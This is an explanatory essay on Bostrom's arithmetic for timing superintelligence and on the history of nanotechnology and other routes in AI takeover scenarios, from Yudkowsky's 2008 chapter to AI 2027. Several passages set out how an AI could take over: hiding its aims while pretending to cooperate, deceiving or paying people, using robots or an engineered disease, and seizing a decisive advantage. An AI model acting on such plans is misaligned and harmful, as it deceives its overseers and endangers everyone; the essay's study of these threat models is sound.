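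Bostrom's lower estimate counts only biological humans, so it doesn't depend on whether simulated people would be conscious. If each star supported ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and a delay would still lose more than 10¹³ lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though these figures seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, starting a year late loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of the total. Bostrom wrote that for utilitarians who want to maximise total happiness, reducing existential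 risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

This result hardly depends on the exact population. If the supercluster could hold only a millionth as many people, the losses from delay and from extinction would both be a millionth as large, and their ratio would be the same. The result does depend on how long the future lasts and on whether creating additional happy people is as good as helping people who already exist. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for effective altruists, notes that writers now usually use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from never expanding into space, or from expanding badly, and not for the loss from expanding late. The paper's title has therefore become associated with the argument against hurrying.

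### Counting only the living

Many people do not think they owe anything to people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, so extinction is terrible because of what it does to its victims, not because it prevents future births.

Bostrom considered the person-affecting view in the last part of *Astronomical Waste*. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first. But if some living people might survive that long, they could gain far more than 40 years. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, and cited Vinge on the Singularity, Freitas on medical nanotechnology and Drexler's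 *Engines of Creation*. On these assumptions, living people have an enormous stake both in avoiding extinction and in not dying of old age first, and someone who holds the person-affecting view has to balance the two.

His citations show that his reason for giving speed this weight comes directly from the longevity and nanotechnology literature. He kept the point in his later work. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, includes the claim that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed" because advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die within the next century.

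The balance is easy to calculate for one year's delay. Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability *p*, and that success would end ageing. If people wait a year, a share *d* of them die in the meantime, but safety research reduces the risk by *c*. A living person's chance of surviving is 1 − *p* without the delay and (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *c*) with it. The two are equal when

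*c* = (1 − *p*) × *d* / (1 − *d*).

About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a launch today carries a 20% risk of death, a year's delay is worth it for living people if it cuts that risk by at least 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4% or less. If the risk is 80%, a cut of 0.15 points is enough, because people who die while waiting would have had little chance of surviving the launch anyway.

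On the total view, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.00000008 percentage points to be worthwhile, assuming a future of a billion years. If only living people count, the required cut is more than seven million times larger, though still small. The table shows how this second figure changes if the risk today is 20%.

| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
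| Success gives survivors practically unlimited lives | 0.60 points |
| Success gives survivors 1,400 more years | 0.53 points |
| Success gives survivors about 170 more years | None needed |
| Unlimited lives, and cryonics saves half of those who die waiting | 0.30 points |
| Unlimited lives, for someone with a 5% chance of dying this year | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited lives, for someone with a 0.07% chance of dying this year | 0.06 points |

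In the second and third rows, the year that people live while waiting counts as a benefit of delay. This benefit matters less as the lives after success get longer, but the required cut never rises above 0.6 points. A longer life increases the loss from dying during the delay and the loss from dying in a failed launch by the same proportion. Even the prospect of immortality therefore does not justify taking unlimited risk to save a year.

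The last two rows show a conflict of interest between old and young, or between sick and healthy people. None of these figures shows how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk, which is the hardest question.

Like Bostrom, Binder (2021) studied such trade-offs. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compared the dangers humanity faces each year without superintelligence with the one-off danger of launching it. Accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, so Binder warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, presumably because these people would launch sooner if the technology were safer.

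### Cryonics as a hedge

Cryonics makes delay less harmful because it gives people who die too early another chance. Hanson and Yudkowsky recommended it within a day of each other in December 2008, after arguing for weeks on *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could improve itself very rapidly. Hanson wrote in *We Agree* that they still agreed on a point they thought was huge, that most people who die today probably "didn't have to die".

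Hanson is sceptical of most medicine because people who get more of it do not seem to be healthier on average. He made an exception for cryonics because, if freezing does not destroy the information in the brain, people in the future could scan the brain and run the mind on a computer. Fight Aging!'s *The Masses Who Don't Have To Die* (2008) shared his post but preferred the prospect of repairing the original body, since a copy might not be the same person.

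Yudkowsky was more insistent. In *You Only Live Twice*, he told readers who had already decided to sign up for cryonics to do so "RIGHT NOW", and pointed out that people usually pay for it through life insurance. He suspected that more people had died while putting off signing up than had ever been cryopreserved. This applies the cost-of-delay argument to an individual's decision. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, later included both posts in the postscript to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

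Their agreement is good evidence against assuming that a belief in cryonics leads to a particular view of AI. If anything, cryonicists should be unusually patient, because someone who expects a 50% chance of revival loses only half as much by dying during a delay. Extinction would also end any chance of reviving the people in storage. Cryonics makes almost no difference to the calculation for the world as a whole, because so few people have signed up.

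### Bostrom's surgery

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom only sketched the question of what would be best for people now alive. He returned to it more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). The economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced the working paper that February in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people die every day. He rejected the comparison of building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, and instead compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

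His simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, they have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives them about 1,400 years on average. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that everyone dies, so the highest acceptable risk is about 97%. If success adds only 20 years, that limit falls to 33%.

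Hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never, so Bostrom then asked how long to wait:

1. Before launch, each person has a constant yearly risk of death *m*₀ = 1/40.
2. After a successful launch, the yearly risk is *m*₁ = 1/1,400.
3. A launch today kills everyone with probability *p*₀. Safety research reduces this risk at a constant rate *r*.
4. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it. Average remaining life is longest if the launch happens after

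*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years.

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
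| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Each yearly fall in risk is proportional, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. Very slow progress favours short delays because people gain little by waiting, and so does very fast progress, because they soon have most of the benefit.

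The assumed death rate has a large effect on these results. A yearly risk of 1/40, or 2.5%, would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom chose it to match an average of 40 remaining years, but a constant risk brings forward many deaths that would really happen in old age. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay under his formula rises from 8 months to about 11 years if the death rate is 0.75%. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but 0.75% is much closer to the truth for the first few years of a delay.

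The 97% figure also depends heavily on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then falls to about 44%. Bostrom includes discounting in his later models, along with the hope that life after superintelligence will be better as well as longer, which would raise the limit to about 72% if life were twice as good.

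### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's practical suggestion comes from a more detailed model, in which developers first have to reach AGI and can then pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after they reach it, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the risk at the start is between 20% and 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

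These pauses end exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so their length depends mostly on how long fast progress is assumed to last. The model therefore adds little evidence that a short pause would be enough. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a period of fast progress are plausible, but nobody knows whether it would last months or decades.

Bostrom summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before full deployment. The king in the fable followed much the same policy, regretting the late start but refusing to launch a week early. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it would be best for living people if developers reached AGI sooner, provided they could still pause afterwards. Competition might prevent them from pausing, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead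 of its rivals.

Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier still. A cure for ageing developed without superintelligence would make it later. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. Research on ageing could therefore make it easier to be cautious about AI.

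Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early, drive research underground or into the military, or become permanent. Enforcing it might require an oppressive worldwide authority. Drexler had made the point about underground research in 1986. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose interests, and whose consent?

Critics mostly attacked what Bostrom had chosen to count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that, besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He compared the paper to a plan for surgery in which a social planner sets the date without asking the patient. He expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration despite its disclaimers.

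Another commenter thought that the choice of ethical view had decided the answer in advance. If only living people matter and only AI can make them immortal, the commenter argued, they should obviously gamble almost everything on AI. Bostrom replied that he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. In earlier papers he had worked out what follows from counting all possible people, and he thought it worth doing the same for a rival view. He added that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. A third participant agreed that most people mainly care about the living, citing falling birth rates and the weak response to climate change. But people who discount the future heavily can still care a great deal about whether humanity survives.

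Others pointed out that some outcomes would be worse than death. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might let them dominate everyone else forever. If an endless life can be much worse than death, longer lives increase the possible loss as well as the possible gain, and the limit of 97% no longer follows.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was angrier. In *Full speed ahead!*, he called the paper's omission of consent "shockingly elitist". He doubted that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wanted a solid majority to consent before anyone built superintelligence, but did not require everyone on Earth to agree, because that would amount to a ban. Surgeons, too, need a patient's consent even when they calculate that an operation would lengthen the patient's life.

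Häggström also worried about how Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would use the argument. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had described AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Bostrom cites that essay for the hope that superintelligence will cure diseases and reverse ageing, in the same footnote as Freitas's book on medical nanotechnology. Nanotechnologists had long hoped for such cures, and that hope had become part of the public case for Anthropic.

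According to Häggström, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) discusses the dangers at length, including misalignment and misuse, but still treats pushing ahead as the only option. It ends with "We have no time to lose." Häggström feared that Bostrom's paper would encourage this attitude. He also suspected, without offering direct evidence, that Amodei was driven more by glory and ambition than by money. The promise of cures is, on its own, a reason to build AI eventually, but it justifies hurrying only if a delay would cause more deaths than it prevents by making AI safer.

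Some opponents of a pause make that further claim, arguing that delaying medical progress would gravely harm billions of living people. Yet many supporters of a pause want longer lives just as much. Yudkowsky has promoted cryonics for years. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The pair have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition.

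Yudkowsky could accept Bostrom's ethical assumptions and still reject hurrying. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk today is 99% and safety research does not reduce it, the best choice is never to launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to wait 35.5 years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how dangerous AI is and how fast researchers can make it safer. In 1999, Yudkowsky himself wanted AI as soon as possible, mainly because of the threat of nanotechnology.

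Several LessWrong users proposed other ways to save people alive today. One asked why Bostrom had modelled AI safety in such detail without estimating the chance that biotechnology would greatly extend life within 20 to 40 years. Another suggested investing in human intelligence and research on lifespan. A third argued that anyone who would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of a very long life should find cryonics more attractive, because it endangers no one else. By the arithmetic of Bostrom's simplest model, a 3% chance of being revived for 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years of life, and people can take that chance after living their ordinary lives.

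Bostrom agreed that progress in either cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for AI. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, and have done so for decades. But almost nobody uses them, and he saw formidable social obstacles to changing that. People would accept longevity medicine more readily, though technical progress had been slow. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considered another reason to pause late rather than early.

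## Nanotechnology as the weapon of a superintelligence, 2001 to 2026

In 2026, Bostrom still based his hopes for medicine partly on nanotechnology, but by then few people who worried about AI treated nanotechnology as a separate danger. In 1999, Yudkowsky had feared that someone would use nanotechnology to destroy the world before anyone could build an AI. In his later scenarios, the AI comes first and invents the nanotechnology.

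The change had begun by 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described an AI that converts the solar system into computers. Such an AI would need a very powerful way of rearranging matter, but he told the story to discuss badly chosen goals. In a book chapter published in 2008, he explained how an AI might get that kind of power. In a survey that same year, AI and nanotechnology tied as threats to human survival.

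### The Oxford survey of 2008

At FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, the organisers asked participants to guess how likely various disasters were before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
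| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnological accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | | | 19% |

Bostrom's 2002 list had ranked the misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, so AI had since caught up with nanotechnology. Participants still thought nanotechnological weapons were more than twice as likely as AI to kill a million people. Their median estimates for AI were the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, which suggests that many expected a very large AI disaster to kill everyone. They thought nanotechnological accidents were one-tenth as likely as nanotechnological weapons to cause extinction, in line with Drexler's view since 1990.

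The survey was informal. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried about them than most. Some participants wanted governments not to fund nanotechnology or AI, while others wanted crash programmes to put both in the right hands, much as Drexler had in 1986.

Later rankings come from individual authors, so they do not show whether the participants changed their minds. Bostrom (2009) still listed the two dangers separately, citing Drexler for nanotechnological weapons and Yudkowsky for superintelligence. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten for AI and one in thirty for engineered pandemics, but gave no separate figure for nanotechnology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*,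 a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, lists nanotechnology with bioweapons and drone swarms as destructive technologies and treats AI takeover as a separate problem.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), Drexler recalled that for years people could discuss nanotechnology but not advanced AI, whereas now "you can talk about advanced AI, but not about advanced nanotechnology".

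The obvious explanation for the change in rankings is that AI advanced quickly and nobody built an assembler. The rankings may also have changed because of how people counted deaths. Someone who expects an AI to invent nanotechnology and use it as a weapon will count those deaths under AI, and so may give a lower figure for nanotechnology without thinking assemblers are less dangerous.

### From thought to physical power

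Good's argument explains how a machine might become far more intelligent than people, but not how it would gain power over the physical world. A program has no hands, and it depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how an AI might overcome this problem:

1. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people gets about 19,000 years of thinking done in a week. Human workers and ordinary machines are extremely slow by comparison, so it looks for a faster way to act.
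2. It works out how to design simple molecular machines, which it can do mostly by thinking.
3. It needs outside help only at the start. A few suppliers make the first parts without knowing what they are for.
4. The first crude machines build better ones, which build better ones still, until the AI controls a manufacturing system that copies itself and does not need people.
5. From then on, events happen at the AI's speed, and people have no time to respond.

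Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week. He said he had imagined the details and a smarter mind might find a better route. He compared the AI to a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer, and who tries another way in if one fails. Refuting one step therefore does not refute the general claim, which also makes the claim hard to test.

The route resembles the one in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which also starts with designed proteins and uses them to build tougher and more versatile machines. Neither Good nor Vinge had described such a sequence, so the resemblance is good evidence that Yudkowsky took it from Drexler. Yudkowsky also shared Drexler's view that a machine can kill without being hostile. His AI feels neither love nor hatred, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

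In the scenario, nanotechnology quickly makes the AI independent of humans. Yudkowsky later explained to forum readers that a pandemic could not simply take its place, because an AI that killed the people who run its power stations would soon shut down. It would need its own industry first.

An AI could expand its machinery much faster with nanotechnology than with ordinary robots and factories. Growing from one kilogram of machinery to a billion tonnes takes about 40 doublings. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gives a doubling time of one hour for factories of the kind Drexler analysed. At that rate, 40 doublings would take less than two days. At the 10,000 seconds per doubling in *Nanosystems*, they would take just under five days. If ordinary robots and factories doubled once a year, they would need 40 years. But an AI that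 already controlled a million tonnes of robots would need only ten more doublings, or ten years. The slower route is therefore much more practical if people build the robots first.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky repeated his argument for building Friendly AI before nanotechnology, but his scenario makes the order less important. If an AI can invent nanotechnology in a week, the two arrive almost together, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether that AI is friendly.

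In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's scenario as one illustration of a more general pattern. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six abilities that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom calls such an ability a superpower only if it far exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI strong in one of these abilities could use it to acquire others.

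An AI takeover might have four stages. Researchers build a seed AI, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, it prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and finally it acts openly. Nanotechnology would shorten the third stage, when people could still discover the plan and switch the AI off.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans control of the planet. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect; elephants, for example, have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

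Some members of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago had roughly modern brains but only simple tools, and that much of human power therefore comes from accumulated knowledge. Another replied that even those people had spread across the world, which chimpanzees never did. The objection is a particular problem for the second step of Yudkowsky's scenario, because an AI cannot arrive at an assembler in a week by thinking alone if new technology comes mostly from long experience with materials.

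### The decisive first mover

Yudkowsky's scenario also requires the AI to succeed before anyone can build a rival. The AI takes the place of Drexler's "leading force", whose small lead in assemblers would bring overwhelming military power.

Bostrom generalised the idea with the term "singleton", meaning any single agency able to solve all the world's major coordination problems. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. In *Superintelligence*, he asked how one project might become a singleton. He called the necessary lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination.

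Whether a project gets this advantage depends on how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes compared with the project's lead over its rivals. In an example Bostrom gave, the leader is six months ahead. It needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It gets there in month 12, and the second project doesn't reach its own crossover until month 15, so the leader has three months to disable a rival that is still fairly weak.

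With the same numbers but a lead of only two months, the rival would pass its crossover in month 11, before the leader had finished. The outcome depends on the length of the final stretch, which is three months here. If that stretch took three days, a lead of a week could be decisive.

The United States had something like this advantage from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power, and did not use it. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with a first strike. The American government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and Stalin rejected the plan.

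Bostrom thought an AI might be less restrained than states or human conspirators. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much, but an AI might value resources without limit and accept the gamble. Human conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the remaining twenty-five. An AI that acts as a single agent does not have this problem.

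The evidence that Bostrom took the general idea from Drexler is mixed. He knew *Engines of Creation* well and had cited it in 2002, but he develops the point in *Superintelligence* through the history of the atomic bomb, and he could have drawn the idea from that history alone. Drexler's influence on Yudkowsky and Soares is much clearer. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement discusses the work of Drexler and Freitas at length, then concludes that such nanotechnology would give its first user a "permanent and decisive strategic advantage".

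The idea also affected research priorities. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that persuading most developers to be careful is not enough if a single careless one can destroy the world. But he also argued that if the first superintelligence can stop all later ones, only the first has to be friendly, and a small group could in principle build it. He thought sudden jumps in intelligence were most likely and planned for them. This reasoning helps explain why the Singularity Institute put technical work ahead of the public movement that Hibbard wanted.

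### Hanson's objection

Gubrud had doubted in 1997 that any country would get far enough ahead to follow Drexler's plan. Hanson raised a similar doubt about AI and argued about it with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single project might very quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, a scenario participants called "foom". Hanson agreed that AI could make the economy grow much faster, but expected many projects to advance together.

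Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed first about which historical precedents applied to AI. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry had each greatly sped up world economic growth without letting one small group take over. Others copied the new methods, bought the products or supplied the parts. Yudkowsky instead compared AI with the appearance of humans, who did not share their gains with chimpanzees. He argued that the economic examples all involved the same kind of human brain, whereas a self-improving AI would change the intelligence that does the inventing.

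Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly a very large stock of useful knowledge and methods. If so, projects that trade with one another would beat one that tries to develop everything itself. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter more, which a small team could find and keep secret.

Hanson thought futurists often imagined self-sufficient systems, including nanotechnological factories, although real economies had become more interdependent as they advanced. A modern factory needs parts from thousands of suppliers. If an AI's factories did too, the AI would still need the rest of the world after placing a few orders. Living cells show that self-sufficient factories are possible, but a cell makes far fewer kinds of products than an industrial economy.

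Hanson also warned that believing in a winner-take-all contest can help cause one, because people who expect a rival to seek total victory have a reason to strike first. Gubrud had worried about the same incentive.

KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, later asked a reading group on *Superintelligence* why intelligence should grow explosively when money, which people can also invest to get more, usually grows steadily. The group also discussed an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, or about an eighth of the total at the time. A team that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's armed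 forces.

Christiano thought governments would be more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than let it take over. But he agreed that a very fast and unexpected change in capabilities could give one project a decisive advantage. Another participant objected that an AI would not need to control half the economy if it could gain control of the world's armies.

The AI industry in 2026 looks more like Hanson's description than Yudkowsky's, since Bostrom put the leading company only a few months ahead of its rivals. This does not settle the dispute, because in Bostrom's example a lead of a few months is enough if the final stage of the rise to superintelligence is quick, and that stage has not happened yet.

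Some later critics of Yudkowsky argue that by the time any AI can develop nanotechnology, weaker AI systems will have shown people what to expect and helped them build defences. Like Carl Feynman's 1997 argument about grey goo, this argument works only if progress is gradual.

### The dispute over feasibility

The first objection was chemical. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Richard Smalley argued that a mechanical arm cannot control a reaction just by pushing two molecules together, because the atoms around them also take part. He said that guiding all those atoms would require something like an enzyme, and enzymes work in water, which rules out most of the materials Drexler wanted to use. Drexler's supporters complained that Smalley had invented an unworkable design and then refuted it.

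In the AI risk community, the dispute was partly about credibility. In *For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post, a writer who had worked in materials science complained that stories about AI and nanotechnology set off "every crackpot alarm I have". The writer thought programmable replicators were less likely than superhuman AI, so adding them to the story could only make it less probable, even if the detail made it feel more convincing.

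Several readers replied that life is already a molecular nanotechnology. A biologist among them answered that life also shows the limits. Cells build nearly everything from a few dozen standard parts, constantly make mistakes and use much of their energy on maintenance. Another reader said that birds would have been a poor guide to what jets can do. The biologist partly agreed, but noted that jets depend on concentrated fuel and a huge industry. This dependence is a serious problem for a scenario in which the machines are supposed to work without an industry behind them.

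Ten years later, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a forum essay by a computational physicist, gave a more detailed criticism based on what had happened when people tried to build the machines. "Diamondoid" here means strong, stiff materials similar to diamond. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle had started working together on a factory that would assemble such materials atom by atom. They hoped to have the basic methods by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030.

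Nearly all their publications were theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, a very small first step towards building anything. The tool attached the pair easily, but pulling the tool away took a lot of energy, and the carbon tended to come away with it. The simulated tool failed four times out of five with germanium in its tip, and every time with silicon. Two tools could also fuse if they touched. In a later simulation by the collaboration, the germanium tool worked reliably, which surprised the physicist.

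Only one experimental group joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had begun as a critic of the idea. His team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few images of the surface, which were too poor to show whether they had moved an atom. They switched to silicon, where they flipped a kind of atomic switch by mechanical force. Moriarty told the physicist that nobody had yet used such probes to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure, and that the world was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario.

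The physicist guessed that such factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. This was one small, underfunded programme, so its failure is weak evidence about what is physically possible. It is better evidence against the idea that good theory is enough, because nobody in the collaboration predicted that diamond would be so hard to image.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on a comparison with living things. Algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves, often in less than a day, and *If Anyone Builds It* treats them as the least that engineers should be able to achieve. Evolution can improve a design only through small changes that are each immediately useful, so it misses designs that need several new parts together. Its products are often far from the physical limits, and aircraft, for example, carry about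 ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. The supplement also defends Drexler's calculations as cautious, since he sketched a robot arm with millions of atoms and a later design needed only 2,596.

It also corrects Freitas's estimates of how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. Following *Nanosystems*, Freitas had assumed that each machine needs heavy shielding because a single radiation hit would disable it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption and think the true limit might be anything from three hours to thirty days.

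Readers found flaws in some of Yudkowsky's simpler explanations. He had said that flesh is weaker than diamond because weak forces, like static cling, hold proteins together. Readers pointed out that diamond is hard but brittle, and that bone resists cracking better than an ordinary diamond does. One physicist thought that the best possible carbon materials would outperform the best biological ones by less than a factor of ten. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not expected diamond to break so easily. Diamond's brittleness weakens his illustration more than his argument, since engineers could use tougher forms of carbon.

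The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. In the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader was 95% confident that some material would allow a general-purpose, self-copying factory. The physicist was equally confident that something more impressive than bacteria was possible. Both thought diamond was an unlikely material; one put the chance at about 5% and the other at 10% at most. But the reader gave roughly even odds that a million superintelligences could build such a factory within a few years, while the physicist did not think they could do it in one year.

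They disagree mainly about experiments. Exact simulation of a reaction quickly becomes impossible as the system grows. The founder of a nanotechnology company noted that methods accurate enough for this work need computing time that grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size takes 128 times as long. Researchers therefore use approximations, which they have to check in a laboratory. According to the physicist, an AI that relies on human technicians works at human speed, and to replace them it would need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build first. The reader answered that people could do the physical work while the AI did the thinking, and that with a whole country's help an automated laboratory might take less than a year to build.

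Yudkowsky and Soares also call their view on this point a guess. They think that designing the machines mostly takes thought and that testing need not take long. A superintelligence would choose its experiments better than people do, but its intelligence would not make a slow chemical process finish sooner.

### Takeover without assemblers

Many people who accept the case for AI risk think it never needed nanotechnology. *For FAI* maintains that a smarter-than-human AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and making allies, as human leaders have done.

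Yudkowsky and Soares adopted a similar strategy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second part tells a takeover story in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. The AI works through people it has paid or deceived, and it uses an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on its help, while robots gradually take over the economy. In the book's supplement, they write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", although they still expect a superintelligence to find something at least as powerful.

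Soares made the more general point in an interview with Clearer Thinking that if an AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own purposes, "we tend to die as a side effect". He reached the same conclusion as the 2008 chapter but did not specify which machines the AI would use.

Robots have a similar role in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In its "Race" ending, the United States and China build huge numbers of robots to compete with each other, so the AI no longer needs human workers. By 2030, according to the summary in *Superintelligence review*, the AI decides that humanity is in its way and kills everyone with a newly developed weapon. By building the robots, governments and companies do most of what molecular machines did in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario.

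Kokotajlo had argued years earlier that an AI might not have to fight humanity as a whole. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's post, one reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice.

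Other writers describe a takeover with hardly any secrecy. If robots and data centres earn more than human businesses, their share of the economy grows, and they can pay for security, lobbying and media influence. People help them because it is profitable. By the time a conflict over land or energy begins, the machines can outbid or overpower everyone else.

These scenarios avoid the chemists' objections, but the takeover takes years instead of days, and for most of that time the AI needs human workers, customers or soldiers. It has to hide its aims for longer, and governments have more chances to notice. People who find the slower scenarios more plausible have more reason to invest in monitoring AI systems and controlling where robots are built. If a takeover could happen in a week, such measures would be nearly useless and only the AI's goals would matter.

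### Advances in molecular design

One part of the 2008 scenario now looks much more realistic. Yudkowsky assumed that an AI could work out how proteins fold, and critics asked how he knew that even a superintelligence could. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Newer systems design proteins that do not exist in nature, which is also the first step of Drexler's route.

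AlphaFold succeeded partly because biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures, which gave it well over 100,000 examples to learn from. No such collection exists for diamond-like machines, because no one has made any. Its success therefore shows that AI can solve a very hard design problem when the data exist, but not that it can do so without them.

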